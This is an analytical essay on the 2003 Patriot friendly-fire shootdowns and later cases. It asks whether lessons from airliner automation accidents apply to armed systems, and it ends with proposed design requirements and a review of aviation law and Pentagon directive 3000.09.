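John Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the crew's role in each of the system's two operating modes. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In semi-automatic mode, the system doesn't fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can still abort a missile in flight, but has few other ways to influence the engagement.

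Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft, and the Army told units not to use the automatic mode when it introduced Patriot in 1984. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used the mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control every step of the engagement.

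### The Tornado

At 02:48 local time on 23 March 2003, a Tornado with a pilot and a navigator was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait and had just begun its descent from about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, reports that a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The IFF check got no reply. The crew fired a missile, which killed both airmen instantly.

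The engagement began when the Patriot classified a descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. Its criteria covered the many such missiles available around the world, and were broad enough that the Tornado met them. The inquiry thought they should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

The IFF check failed on both the aircraft and the battery. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had worked when ground crew tested it before the engines started, but it later had a fault, most likely a loss of power that set off no warning in the cockpit. The battery could also have checked for Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery and could not see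 the wider air picture.

The airmen had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but a crew could use it only if they knew their IFF had failed. In *Blue On Blue*, a report for a Texas television station, Riggs (2004) says that soldiers at another Patriot battery first heard that the dead crew were at fault. The British inquiry concluded that the navigator had not switched the IFF off, by accident or on purpose. The commander who reviewed the inquiry recommended a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure and an IFF check with a controller after every take-off.

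The Army had trained Patriot crews "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their training covered generic threats but gave little attention to false alarms. The Ministry of Defence says that this crew had about one minute to decide, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) puts the decision time at less than 10 seconds. The British figure is probably more reliable, because the inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from US witnesses, while Hawley mentions the time only in passing.

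US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but listed those rules as a contributory factor.

### The F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted targets checked again before batteries fired any missile. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, which prevented firing, but left the system in automatic mode.

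On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from central Iraq. A Patriot battery reported one of them to battalion headquarters as an Iraqi missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, also detected a missile and concluded that the missile was aimed at it, and headquarters agreed. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", according to the official summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

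An officer at headquarters then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley writes that the officer only wanted to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, so the system fired as soon as a launcher was ready. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed.

The Washington Post reports that the command centre ordered the launch itself, but two other accounts support Hawley. Riggs, who had been embedded with the battalion before the shootdown, says an order to bring the launchers up set off an automatic launch. According to the official summary, as quoted in NBC News Clone's *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a reformatted news story, headquarters ordered the battery "to launch status", and soldiers violated the procedures for doing so.

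#### Why the batteries agreed

Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference between radars. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars close to one another followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce a false missile track. If this happened on 2 April, the second battery's report did little to confirm the first, because both errors had the same cause. Similarly, on Lufthansa 1829, the aircraft's computers rejected the reading from a working vane because two frozen vanes agreed with each other.

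A Patriot battery in Jordan had seen false tracks before the invasion, but according to an internal Army report that Riggs quotes, nobody told the units in Kuwait supporting the Marines. White's battalion had seen them too. Riggs was present when an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran into the battalion's operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!" because what the screens showed as a missile was a Navy F/A-18.

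The soldiers therefore knew that false tracks existed but had no reliable way to recognise one. Riggs's unnamed sources say that the track on 2 April looked unlike any false track the crew had seen. The operators could have called up its speed, which would have helped them tell an aircraft from a missile, but the interceptors launched before anyone checked.

### Who fired?

| | Tornado | F/A-18 |
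|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A flight path that fitted the broad criteria for an anti-radiation missile, with no IFF reply | A track classified as a ballistic missile, with automatic mode on and a launcher ready |
| Data that failed | The aircraft's IFF, and the battery's missing codes and communications | A false radar track that a second battery seemed to confirm |
| Crew's training | React quickly and trust the system | The same |
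| Who released the missile | The crew | The system, after a human order to ready the launchers |

The Patriot crew decided to fire on the Tornado, so the system did not take control from them. Its computer gave them a false classification, which makes the case closer to a false stall warning than to MCAS.

The F/A-18 case is less clear. Soldiers had chosen automatic mode, but it had no effect while the launchers were on standby. By ordering the launchers readied, the officer unintentionally gave the machine authority to fire. A person's action started the change, so strictly this was not a takeover either. Similarly, the crew of Lion Air 610 unknowingly allowed MCAS to start again when they retracted the flaps.

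The officer who gave the order either did not know that the battery was in automatic mode or had forgotten. Unlike airline pilots, who sit in front of the same displays, the officer and the battery's crew were in different vehicles, so the officer may not have been able to see the setting that made the order dangerous.

Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missiles in flight, and calls this hindsight. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted.

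### Nine missiles and 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and the board estimated that the roughly 60 Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times.

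At that scale, even a very low error rate matters. Suppose the units made one million observations of friendly aircraft, and one in 500,000 led to a shot. They would shoot at two friendly aircraft. If they also engaged nine real missiles, 18% of all engagements would be mistakes, which was the actual share in 2003. A test with 10,000 friendly tracks would have only a 2% chance of producing even one such error.

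The board found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, in which most tracks are hostile and a hesitant crew lets missiles through, but in Iraq almost everything in the air was friendly. The board also found that the encrypted IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this for years, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

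After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. This made false engagements less likely, but a ballistic missile often arrives before a battery can get approval. Hawley writes that the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, so the restriction was never tested.

### Is an untrained crew a safeguard?

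Hawley argues that an automated system run by an inadequately trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". A crew is useful as a safeguard only if it rejects the computer's false classifications. A crew that approves everything the computer recommends produces the same result as automatic mode.

The way the Army prepared its crews supports this. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but according to Hawley, operators were never taught this. After 1991 the Army cut training time and used less experienced crews. Its own board of inquiry criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews "trained to such a limited standard". Hawley had warned about the automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so the argument is not merely hindsight.

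Other evidence suggests that the claim is too strong. About 100 miles south of the battery that shot down White, another crew received orders to fire on the second F/A-18, which its screens also showed as a missile. That crew had more time, waited to examine the flight data and held its fire. The next day, the crew of the battery that had killed White saw 15 missile tracks at once and had lost contact with headquarters. It was allowed to fire but did not, because its officers no longer trusted the system. Both accounts are hard to confirm because they come from Riggs's unnamed sources and the battalion's data recorders were not working.

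If these accounts are true, the crews were a real check on the system. The officers who held back on 3 April had received no new training overnight, but they had learned that the system could be wrong. Telling crews this before the war would have taken very little effort.

The Army's changes after 2003 might not have been enough. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software meant to correct the problems of 2003. Hawley's team found that the test unit's training had missed its goals and that friendly-fire errors were still too frequent. By 2017 the Army was teaching crews to question the system's classifications, but similar mistakes still happened in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

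Hawley has come to doubt that any training can make people reliable at watching a machine for long, uneventful periods and then intervening within seconds. If he is right, well-trained crews have this problem too, and better training can only reduce it.

### Was the mistake made when the Army bought the software?

Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that the decisive errors came much earlier. Raytheon developed Patriot's software in a fixed sequence of requirements, design, construction and testing. The soldiers who would use it tried it only near the end, when changing the basic design was too expensive. Hawley told Ding about an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already paid for it.

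A 1991 case supports Ding particularly well. A Scud hit a US barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 soldiers after a Patriot failed to intercept it. The software had a timing error that made tracking less precise the longer the computer ran. Specialists had written a correction but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the system that long without restarting it. The designers had made a false assumption about the operators, as Boeing later did with MCAS, and better crew drills would not have corrected it.

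The argument is less complete for 2003. The British inquiry found that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, although Ding thinks even experienced operators could not have reduced the risk much because they had too little time and information. Better procurement might have produced narrower criteria and a clearer display, but the Army could also have taught crews about false alarms without changing the software.

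Ding's example of a better method is the planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, whose developers worked closely with its users and fixed an overload within 12 hours. This is good evidence that close contact with users helps developers fix visible problems quickly. A classification error that appears once in several hundred thousand tracks is harder to fix, because users may not see it until it kills someone.

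Hawley and Ding disagree less than their different emphases suggest. Like Ding, Hawley criticises the one-way development process, and Ding relies heavily on Hawley's evidence. They differ mainly over how much a good crew can do with a bad design. The Tornado shootdown suggests that a good crew can do more than Ding allows, at least when it has a minute to act.

### Do soldiers trust machines too much?

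Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system even when other evidence contradicts it. Hawley's project found it in the Patriot crews of 2003. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) tested whether future officers are especially prone to it. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from an earlier survey of the public in nine countries.

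Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst, described as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's recommendation 3.9% of the time, compared with 9.0% for the public. When only rounds in which the AI was wrong are counted, the estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as thoroughly tested, while the description made little difference to the public.

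The cadets were already better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, so skill alone probably does not explain the difference. But the public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI tools had become far more familiar, so the study cannot show that military training caused the difference.

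Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of rounds. These figures probably overstate distrust of the AI. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and AI advice was given in 44% of rounds, which would make about 519 rounds with advice. Kahn and colleagues count 516, so they seem to include rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had no reason to change it.

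The results are encouraging, but a Patriot crew faces a harder task. The cadets judged the aircraft before they heard the advice, and the researchers measured automation bias only in rounds where participants could check the answer by eye. The Patriot crews saw the computer's classification first and never saw the aircraft. The experiment also didn't test whether people fail to act when a machine gives no alert.

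Ignoring correct data can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Altitude data from the ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a case of people rejecting correct information from a machine. Ding points out that the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitudes during combat. On Ding's account, the crew may have misread the system rather than distrusted it.

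### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In December 2024 another US cruiser, USS Gettysburg, fired at F/A-18s from its own carrier group over the Red Sea. It destroyed one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed a second. The aircraft it destroyed had been descending towards its carrier, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets* (2025).

Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the Navy's investigation found a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. According to Task & Purpose, investigators called the incident "preventable" and thought physiological and psychological factors may have made it harder for the sailors on watch to understand what was happening. The ship also tracked a third friendly aircraft but did not fire at it.

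These findings match two of the weaknesses seen in 2003, unreliable equipment and poor preparation, but they do not point to a hidden trigger like the one that launched the missiles at White's aircraft.

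## Does the comparison with armed systems hold?

The shootdowns resemble the airliner accidents in several ways, but a few similar cases do not prove that lessons from one field apply in another. The argument that they do has four steps:

1. Some armed systems change authority by themselves, through takeovers, hand-backs and limits, as airliners do.
2. Their triggers, sensors and operators can fail as those of airliners did.
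3. The conditions that made such failures deadly in the air are at least as strong in combat.
4. The lessons of the airliner accidents therefore carry over to armed systems.

The last step needs more than the first three. Two machines can fail in the same way and still need different remedies.

### Who has made the comparison

The comparison is older than the main accidents. Olson (2001), in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation*, a student paper at the US Air Force's Air University, reviewed research on airline cockpits and concluded that its findings apply to all highly automated military systems. Two findings are especially relevant to weapons. A pilot may be responsible for the flight without the authority to override the machine, and machines often stop working suddenly, whereas a tired colleague would get worse gradually. But Olson studied only transport aircraft,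 so the review doesn't establish that the findings apply to weapons.

Paul Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued for this comparison in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016). He discussed Air France 447 alongside the Patriot shootdowns and the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island. His argument relies on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Under this theory, accidents are rare but inevitable when a system's parts interact in ways nobody can foresee and one failure spreads before anyone can step in. Scharre thought human operators were mainly useful for stopping the second and third mistakes, since the first may happen too fast to prevent.

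In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Puscas (2022) of the UN's disarmament research institute called automation a forerunner of autonomy and drew civilian lessons mainly from cars. One lesson is that drivers are especially at risk between partial and high automation, when they believe the car is doing more than it is.

The Georgetown University brief *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) discusses the 737 MAX and Air France 447 alongside Patriot and Aegis. It uses the aircraft to illustrate technical design and the weapons to illustrate training and organisation, so it does not argue that all four failed for the same reason. It concludes that keeping a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident.

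These works are less reliable on the accidents themselves. Scharre puts Air France 447's speed probes on the wings (they are on the nose) and cites the crash as a case of people intervening unnecessarily, but the autopilot had already disconnected, so the pilots had to fly. The Georgetown brief attributes the Air France and MAX crashes to automation bias, although the MAX pilots fought the automatic trim and the Air France crew did not act on a correct stall warning. The works also contradict each other on USS Vincennes. Puscas blames too much trust in Aegis, while the brief says the crew failed to take in what Aegis correctly showed.

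### Modes that people choose

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the US policy group ARI, lists weapons that can select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions. They include Patriot, Aegis, the Phalanx gun that defends ships at close range, and loitering munitions like the Harpy, which circle over an area until they find a target.

A person normally selects the mode or launches the weapon beforehand, so the first premise is less settled than it seems. On Aegis, for example, a setting called Auto-Special lets the system fire at any threat that meets set parameters unless a sailor halts it. Someone has to activate that setting, whereas no one had to activate MCAS.

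Some military systems do start changes by themselves. C-RAM, which shoots down rockets and mortar shells over US bases, automatically creates a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. If it blocks firing there, the limit is much like Airbus's. Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, writes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that the Global Hawk, a large military drone, takes over and lands itself at an emergency airfield if it loses the link to its operators.

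The Global Hawk, however, is unarmed and takes over only the flying. The clearest examples of a machine giving itself authority to fire are still proposals. Puscas cites a 2015 US Air Force report on "flexible autonomy", under which authority could shift to the machine when the operator loses the connection or has too little time to approve each action.

Read strictly, the first premise is well supported for limits and for flying but has little support for firing. It can be repaired, because people also choose modes by accident. In 1994 the copilot of an Airbus A300 approaching Nagoya, Japan, accidentally engaged the go-around mode, which makes the aircraft climb away from the runway. The autopilot trimmed the tail to raise the nose while the pilots used the elevators to lower it so they could land. They did not realize what the trim was doing, and the design at the time did not let them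 override the autopilot by force on the controls. The aircraft pitched up almost to vertical, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

The copilot started this change, not the system, but the crew was no better off than if the system had acted alone. The officer who ordered Patriot launchers to "ready" in 2003, with the battery still in automatic mode, made the same kind of mistake. Olson calls it a mode error, in which the same input has very different effects depending on a setting the operator has lost track of.

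A better first premise would be that some armed systems gain or lose authority when their operators did not intend it. The F/A-18 shootdown supports this premise. The Tornado shootdown does not, because the battery's crew decided to fire. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity* reports that the battery was in automatic mode, but Scharre describes an operator approving the shot, which is consistent with the British inquiry.

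### Too few hours to find the faults

The Patriot cases show that a weapon's trigger, sensors and crew can all fail. Scharre and Ding disagree about why. If Perrow's theory is right, some of these failures follow from complexity itself. *Machine Failing* rejects this explanation for the missed Scud at Dhahran, because a correction already existed. The MAX also had a known fix, so it fits Ding's view too. The second premise holds either way, because it requires only that such failures happen.

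A harder objection to answer is that airlines find rare faults by flying a great many hours, and weapons run for far fewer. Even if all 60 or so Patriot units in Iraq had been switched on for the whole 30 days, they would have accumulated about 43,000 hours. The A330 and A340 had flown 28 million hours by the time investigators assessed the flaw behind Qantas 72.

Some invented rates illustrate how a weapon can get through years of training with a fault that kills people in its first campaign. Suppose the fault appears once in 20,000 hours. In an airline fleet that flies 3 million hours a year, it would appear 150 times in the first year. If Patriot units spent a total of 5,000 hours a year in exercises, it would appear once in four years, and crews might take it for a quirk of the exercise. In a month of war, it would appear about twice.

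This weakens the fourth premise but not the second. Much of the improvement in airliner safety came from learning from incidents in which nobody died, like the thirteen earlier flights with unreliable speed readings. The industry acted too slowly even in that case, and a military has far fewer such incidents to learn from.

Newer weapons may also have triggers that are harder to describe. MCAS activated when an angle exceeded a threshold, which Boeing could have explained in one sentence in the manual. Software that learns to recognise targets from examples has no condition that can be stated so simply. Cummings shows a program that recognised a school bus, a scooter and a fire engine in normal positions but misidentified them when tipped over or at odd angles. Image recognition has improved greatly since 2019, but the designers of a learned trigger may still be unable to tell the operator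 exactly what sets it off, because they don't fully know.

### Ice does not aim

Combat does reproduce some of the conditions in the cockpit. After the 2003 shootdowns, Army general Michael Vane described a Patriot crew's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom, followed by one minute of panic". The event that the system is built to detect is also rare in both settings. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* stresses how few missiles Patriot crews in Iraq had to pick out among friendly aircraft, and stall protection on airliners likewise runs for millions of ordinary hours and encounters only a handful of real stalls.

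The third premise is plausible for air defence and for targets that appear suddenly, but much less so for planned strikes. Planners usually spend days or weeks on a strike against a fixed target, working with analysts and lawyers. They can still be wrong. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for a warehouse, and three journalists died. But no machine surprised its operator in that case, and nobody had to react within seconds.

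The main difference is that armed systems face an enemy. Aviation's safety figures treat failures as chance events, and a fault that occurs once in a billion hours is tolerable because no one is trying to cause it. An enemy who discovers such a fault in a weapon can trigger it on purpose, so the chance rate no longer predicts how often it will occur. Scharre distinguishes between hacking a system, feeding it false data, and exploiting its predictable behaviour. The last requires no access to the software, only a good idea of what triggers the behaviour.

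Redundancy also helps less. An enemy who sends the same false signal to two sensors makes both fail together every time, so the second sensor adds no protection. Sensors of different kinds still help, because the enemy has to deceive each one separately.

Every copy of a weapon also has the same software, so an enemy who found a flaw could save it and use it against every copy on the same day. Scharre contrasts this risk with human error, since thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once. Copies of an airliner share software too, but birds and faulty repairs affect one aircraft at a time, and regulators were able to ground the MAX after the second crash.

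The most obvious lesson of the MAX, that operators should know what triggers the system, is also harder to apply to armed systems, because an enemy who obtains a Patriot crew's manual can learn the trigger too. The FAA could publish a warning after Lion Air 610, but a military has to tell its crews and hope that the information doesn't leak.

This strengthens the third premise where it applies, because combat adds a cause of failure that aviation mostly lacks. It also weakens the fourth, because remedies designed for chance failures may not work against an opponent who studies them.

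### Who gets hurt

A pilot who crashes usually dies with the passengers. Fear therefore gives the pilot a strong reason to question a machine that is behaving strangely, which is also in the passengers' interest.

In the Tornado case, the Patriot crew believed that a missile was coming at them. Fear for their own lives gave them a reason to fire, and the people a mistake would harm were in the aircraft. The next day, according to Scharre, a US F-16 pilot found that a Patriot radar had locked on to the F-16, and destroyed the radar. Nobody was killed. The episode has no real equivalent in civil aviation, where an error by one system does not lead to an attack on it.

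Moving drone operators out of danger removes their fear for their own safety. Cummings considers this an advantage of drones, though operators still have to absorb too much information in too little time. But Puscas reports a worry that distance acts as a "moral buffer" between operators and the harm they do. Both effects may be real, and either way a drone operator's situation differs from a pilot's.

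Airliners and armed systems also differ in what happens after an accident. An essay from the Hoover Institution proposes air crash investigation as a precedent for weapons, because it traces responsibility back through training, design and testing. Safety investigators do not assign blame, but the precedent is still a good one. It will be hard to copy because relatives of airliner victims can sue and independent agencies publish what they find. The US military largely investigated its own shootdowns of 2003, and when a weapon's victims are foreign civilians, they may have nobody to press their case.

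### When stopping is safe

Airliners and armed systems differ most in what happens if the machine stops. Engineers speak of a safe state, a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm even if nobody does anything more. A weapon often has one, because it can hold fire. An airliner in flight does not, and Scharre acknowledges in a footnote about humans as a last safeguard that a pilot who takes over still has to fly the aircraft to the ground.

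Designers are tempted to have an automated system hand control back to a human. Igor Cherepinsky, who worked on automated helicopters at Sikorsky, told Breaking Defense that "when we don't know how to do something", designers return control to a human who may have no chance of success. Aircraft designers who do this are admitting failure, but it may be the right choice for a weapon.

| Situation | If the machine stops and nobody acts | Is stopping safe? |
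|---|---|---|
| A330 in cruise | The aircraft gradually leaves its safe range | No |
| Patriot, with a false or friendly track | Nothing happens | Yes |
| Patriot, with a real missile | The missile arrives | No |
| Loitering weapon without a link | It attacks nothing, but still has to come down somewhere | For firing, yes; for flying, no |

#### An incoming missile

A Patriot crew cannot be sure whether the track on its screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft, so whether it is safer to hold fire depends on how likely each is and how many people could die. Suppose that an interceptor always destroys its target, and that a missile that isn't intercepted kills 28 people, as the Scud did at Dhahran. If the track might instead be a two-seat aircraft like the Tornado, fewer people die on average if the crew fires once the chance of a real missile exceeds 2 in 30, or about 7%. If it might be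 an airliner with 290 people on board, like the one USS Vincennes shot down, the chance has to exceed 290 in 318, or about 91%.

This counts only lives, and leaves out the law of war and the many missiles that would hit nobody. But it does show that a weapon cannot always stop safely. Holding fire is the right choice in most doubtful cases near an airliner route, but it may be more dangerous than firing over a crowded barracks with little friendly traffic.

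Time pressure makes a late hand-back worse. Cummings notes that even a fully attentive person needs about half a second to see a problem and act, and understanding an unfamiliar screen takes far longer. If a missile will arrive in 20 seconds and the crew needs 30 to make sense of the track, returning the decision to them is in effect a decision not to fire. Scharre compares this to fast chess, in which a human partner with only 30 to 60 seconds per move adds nothing to the computer and may make its play worse. At least 30 countries have defensive weapons with automatic modes because attacks can come too fast for people to respond.

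The lesson of Air France 447 applies here almost unchanged. A machine that hands back control in the last seconds leaves an unprepared crew with a problem that gets worse if they do nothing. But unlike the Air France pilots, this crew can correctly decline to act if they have good reason to think the track is false.

#### A loitering weapon that loses its link

The Harpy spends more than two and a half hours searching for enemy radars, dives into one and cannot return. If a similar weapon needed an operator's approval before attacking and its link failed during the search, it could not hand the decision back because it could not reach the operator.

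Scharre describes three rules for uncrewed vehicles that lose their radio link. A "fail-safe" vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one may choose new targets. Under the third rule, the vehicle takes over when the link is lost, so an enemy can cause a takeover by jamming the radio. The operator then cannot see what the vehicle does or stop it.

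The damage an error can do then depends largely on how long the weapon keeps searching. A fast anti-radar missile flies for about four and a half minutes and must be launched towards a known or likely target. A weapon like the Harpy can search for hours but can make only one wrong attack. Scharre's hypothetical drone, with several missiles and 8 to 24 hours in the air, could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

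If the weapon holds fire instead, bystanders are safe. However, the weapon is wasted, and the radar survives and may later help to shoot down friendly aircraft. That can be serious, but it does not put everyone nearby in immediate danger, as an autopilot disconnecting can.

Like an airliner, though, the weapon still has to fly. The Global Hawk solves this problem by landing itself, but a weapon that cannot land needs somewhere harmless to crash. In 1999 the crew of an F-15E was guiding a bomb by its camera towards a suspected radar in Serbia when the outline of a church appeared. Three seconds before impact they steered the bomb into an empty field, which they could do only because their link was working.

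An airliner's computers fly the aircraft continuously, and it is dangerous for them to stop. A loitering weapon's computers handle both flying and firing. The aviation lesson, that the machine should keep control when nobody is ready to take over, holds for the flying. Applying it to the firing would be a mistake, because it would let an attack continue when nobody could stop it.

### Certified performance or human control?

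Cummings thinks the debate about human control is about the wrong question. "Meaningful human control" could describe someone who launches a weapon from 4,000 miles away, or someone who watches it until impact with a few seconds to call it off, and neither kind of control is obviously meaningful. People with full control also make terrible mistakes. In 1994, two US F-15 pilots over northern Iraq misidentified two US Army helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. One investigation found 130 human errors.

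Cummings would instead require certification in two layers. A senior human would certify that a target is legitimate and set the conditions for attacking it. Rigorous tests must also have shown that the weapon identifies and engages such targets better than people would in similar circumstances. Cummings thinks that a cruise missile aimed at a well-mapped building already meets this standard, and that if a weapon ever met it for moving targets, militaries would be obliged to use it. Cummings also wants to end US manufacturers' legal protection against claims over battlefield accidents.

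But the 737 MAX was certified. John McDermid, a safety engineer, argues in the University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) that MCAS was autonomous in effect, since it made decisions about stalls without involving the pilots. He also notes doubts about how far the FAA relied on Boeing's own work, and thinks that existing methods of assurance are at their limits with such systems.

This is a fair warning about certification in practice, because a weapon could be certified on a guess about its operators, as the MAX was. It is a weaker objection to the standard Cummings proposes, because MCAS never had to outperform pilots. Its approval depended on human control as a backup, which failed on two of the three flights where MCAS activated wrongly.

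A bigger problem is that the tests may be impossible to carry out. To show with 95% confidence that a weapon fires on fewer than one in 500,000 friendly aircraft, testers would need about 1.5 million encounters without an error. Those encounters would also have to resemble the next war, including any tricks an enemy invents after seeing the weapon in use. Cummings concedes that certifying such systems is an unsolved problem for both civilian and military users.

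ARI makes a more modest case for certifying weapons before the military signs a contract. By the time a weapon reaches its operators, its design has largely fixed what they can see and stop, so reviewers should find out earlier where it is likely to fail. On this view, certification supports human control and need not replace it.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) defend human control on grounds that a weapon's accuracy cannot fully address. They want a person who can act as a fail-safe, someone accountable for the attack, and a moral agent behind the decision to use force. The kind of control could vary with the weapon's mission, its surroundings and the way it works. A weapon that outperformed every soldier might make a human fail-safe less necessary, but the need for accountability and moral agency would remain.

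The MAX crashes show a drawback of their position. McDermid invokes the principle that "ought implies can", so if pilots ought to override a system, its designers must make sure that they can. Making an operator accountable for a shot they had no real chance to prevent meets the demand for human control only formally.

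## Requirements that follow for armed systems

It is fair to hold an operator responsible for a shot only if the weapon's designers left the operator a real chance to prevent it. The airliner and Patriot cases suggest seven requirements that would help preserve that chance, and an inspector could check each one on a finished weapon.

1. Disclose every trigger. The manual lists each condition under which the weapon gains or loses authority to fire, and the sensors involved. The crew of Lion Air 610 retracted the flaps without knowing that this would restart MCAS.
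2. Confirm the trigger by independent means. The weapon checks a target with a source that the same fault or trick would not mislead. In 2003 two Patriot batteries agreed on a missile that did not exist.
3. Cap the authority that moves. Each activation covers a fixed number of shots, area and period, and going further needs a person's approval. MCAS had no limit on its total movement until Boeing redesigned it.
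4. Prevent silent repetition. Once an operator has stopped an engagement, the same trigger cannot restart it until the operator acknowledges a message. MCAS could restart five seconds after each correction.
5. Announce each change and its reason. On Air France 447 an alarm announced that the autopilot had disconnected, but no message named the airspeed readings as the cause.
6. Make the override work under load. One action stops the firing, with no diagnosis first, even at the busiest moment. On Ethiopian 302 the cutout switches stopped MCAS but left the pilots with a hand wheel that they apparently could not turn.
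7. Test with ordinary operators who get no warning and face all the alerts at once. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS left out the stick shaker and the airspeed and altitude alerts.

Disclosure need not be long. In 2003, two settings determined whether a Patriot battery could fire:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires if an operator authorises it |
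| Automatic mode | Cannot fire | Fires unless an operator stops it |

The officer who ordered the launchers to "ready" moved the battery from the bottom left cell of the table to the bottom right. A card printed with the table would have shown the danger, but the officer would still have needed a display of the current mode.

If a weapon learned to recognise targets from examples, no full description of what it treats as a target is short enough to fit on a card. Its designers could instead list the conditions in which they tested it and the objects it mistook for targets.

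### What aviation law now demands

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, after the two MAX crashes. It requires manufacturers to give the FAA the design details and failure modes of any system that operates safety-critical controls or changes the flight path without a command from the crew. That description is close to the definition of a takeover, and it would cover MCAS regardless of its hazard class.

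The act also requires a manufacturer's safety assessment of a significant design change to consider the effects on the whole aircraft and use realistic pilot response times. The FAA must itself check the assumptions about human behaviour before delegating the review of a critical feature to the manufacturer. But a feature counts as critical only if its failure could be hazardous or catastrophic. Boeing had put MCAS in the lower "major" class because it was too optimistic about pilots, and the same mistake could still keep a feature out of the FAA's check.

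Another section of the act requires new airliners to have an alerting system that helps the crew decide which failure to deal with first. Congress later exempted the last two MAX models in exchange for the angle-of-attack improvements. Neither the act nor the FAA's 2024 guidance requires manufacturers to test how crews respond when surprised.

### Directive 3000.09

The closest US counterpart for weapons is Pentagon directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates its latest update to January 2023. That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets by themselves once someone has activated them, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected.

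The directive is meant to reduce unintended engagements, in which force hits people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". Both Patriot shootdowns fit this definition. The crew that hit the Tornado, for example, meant to destroy a missile.

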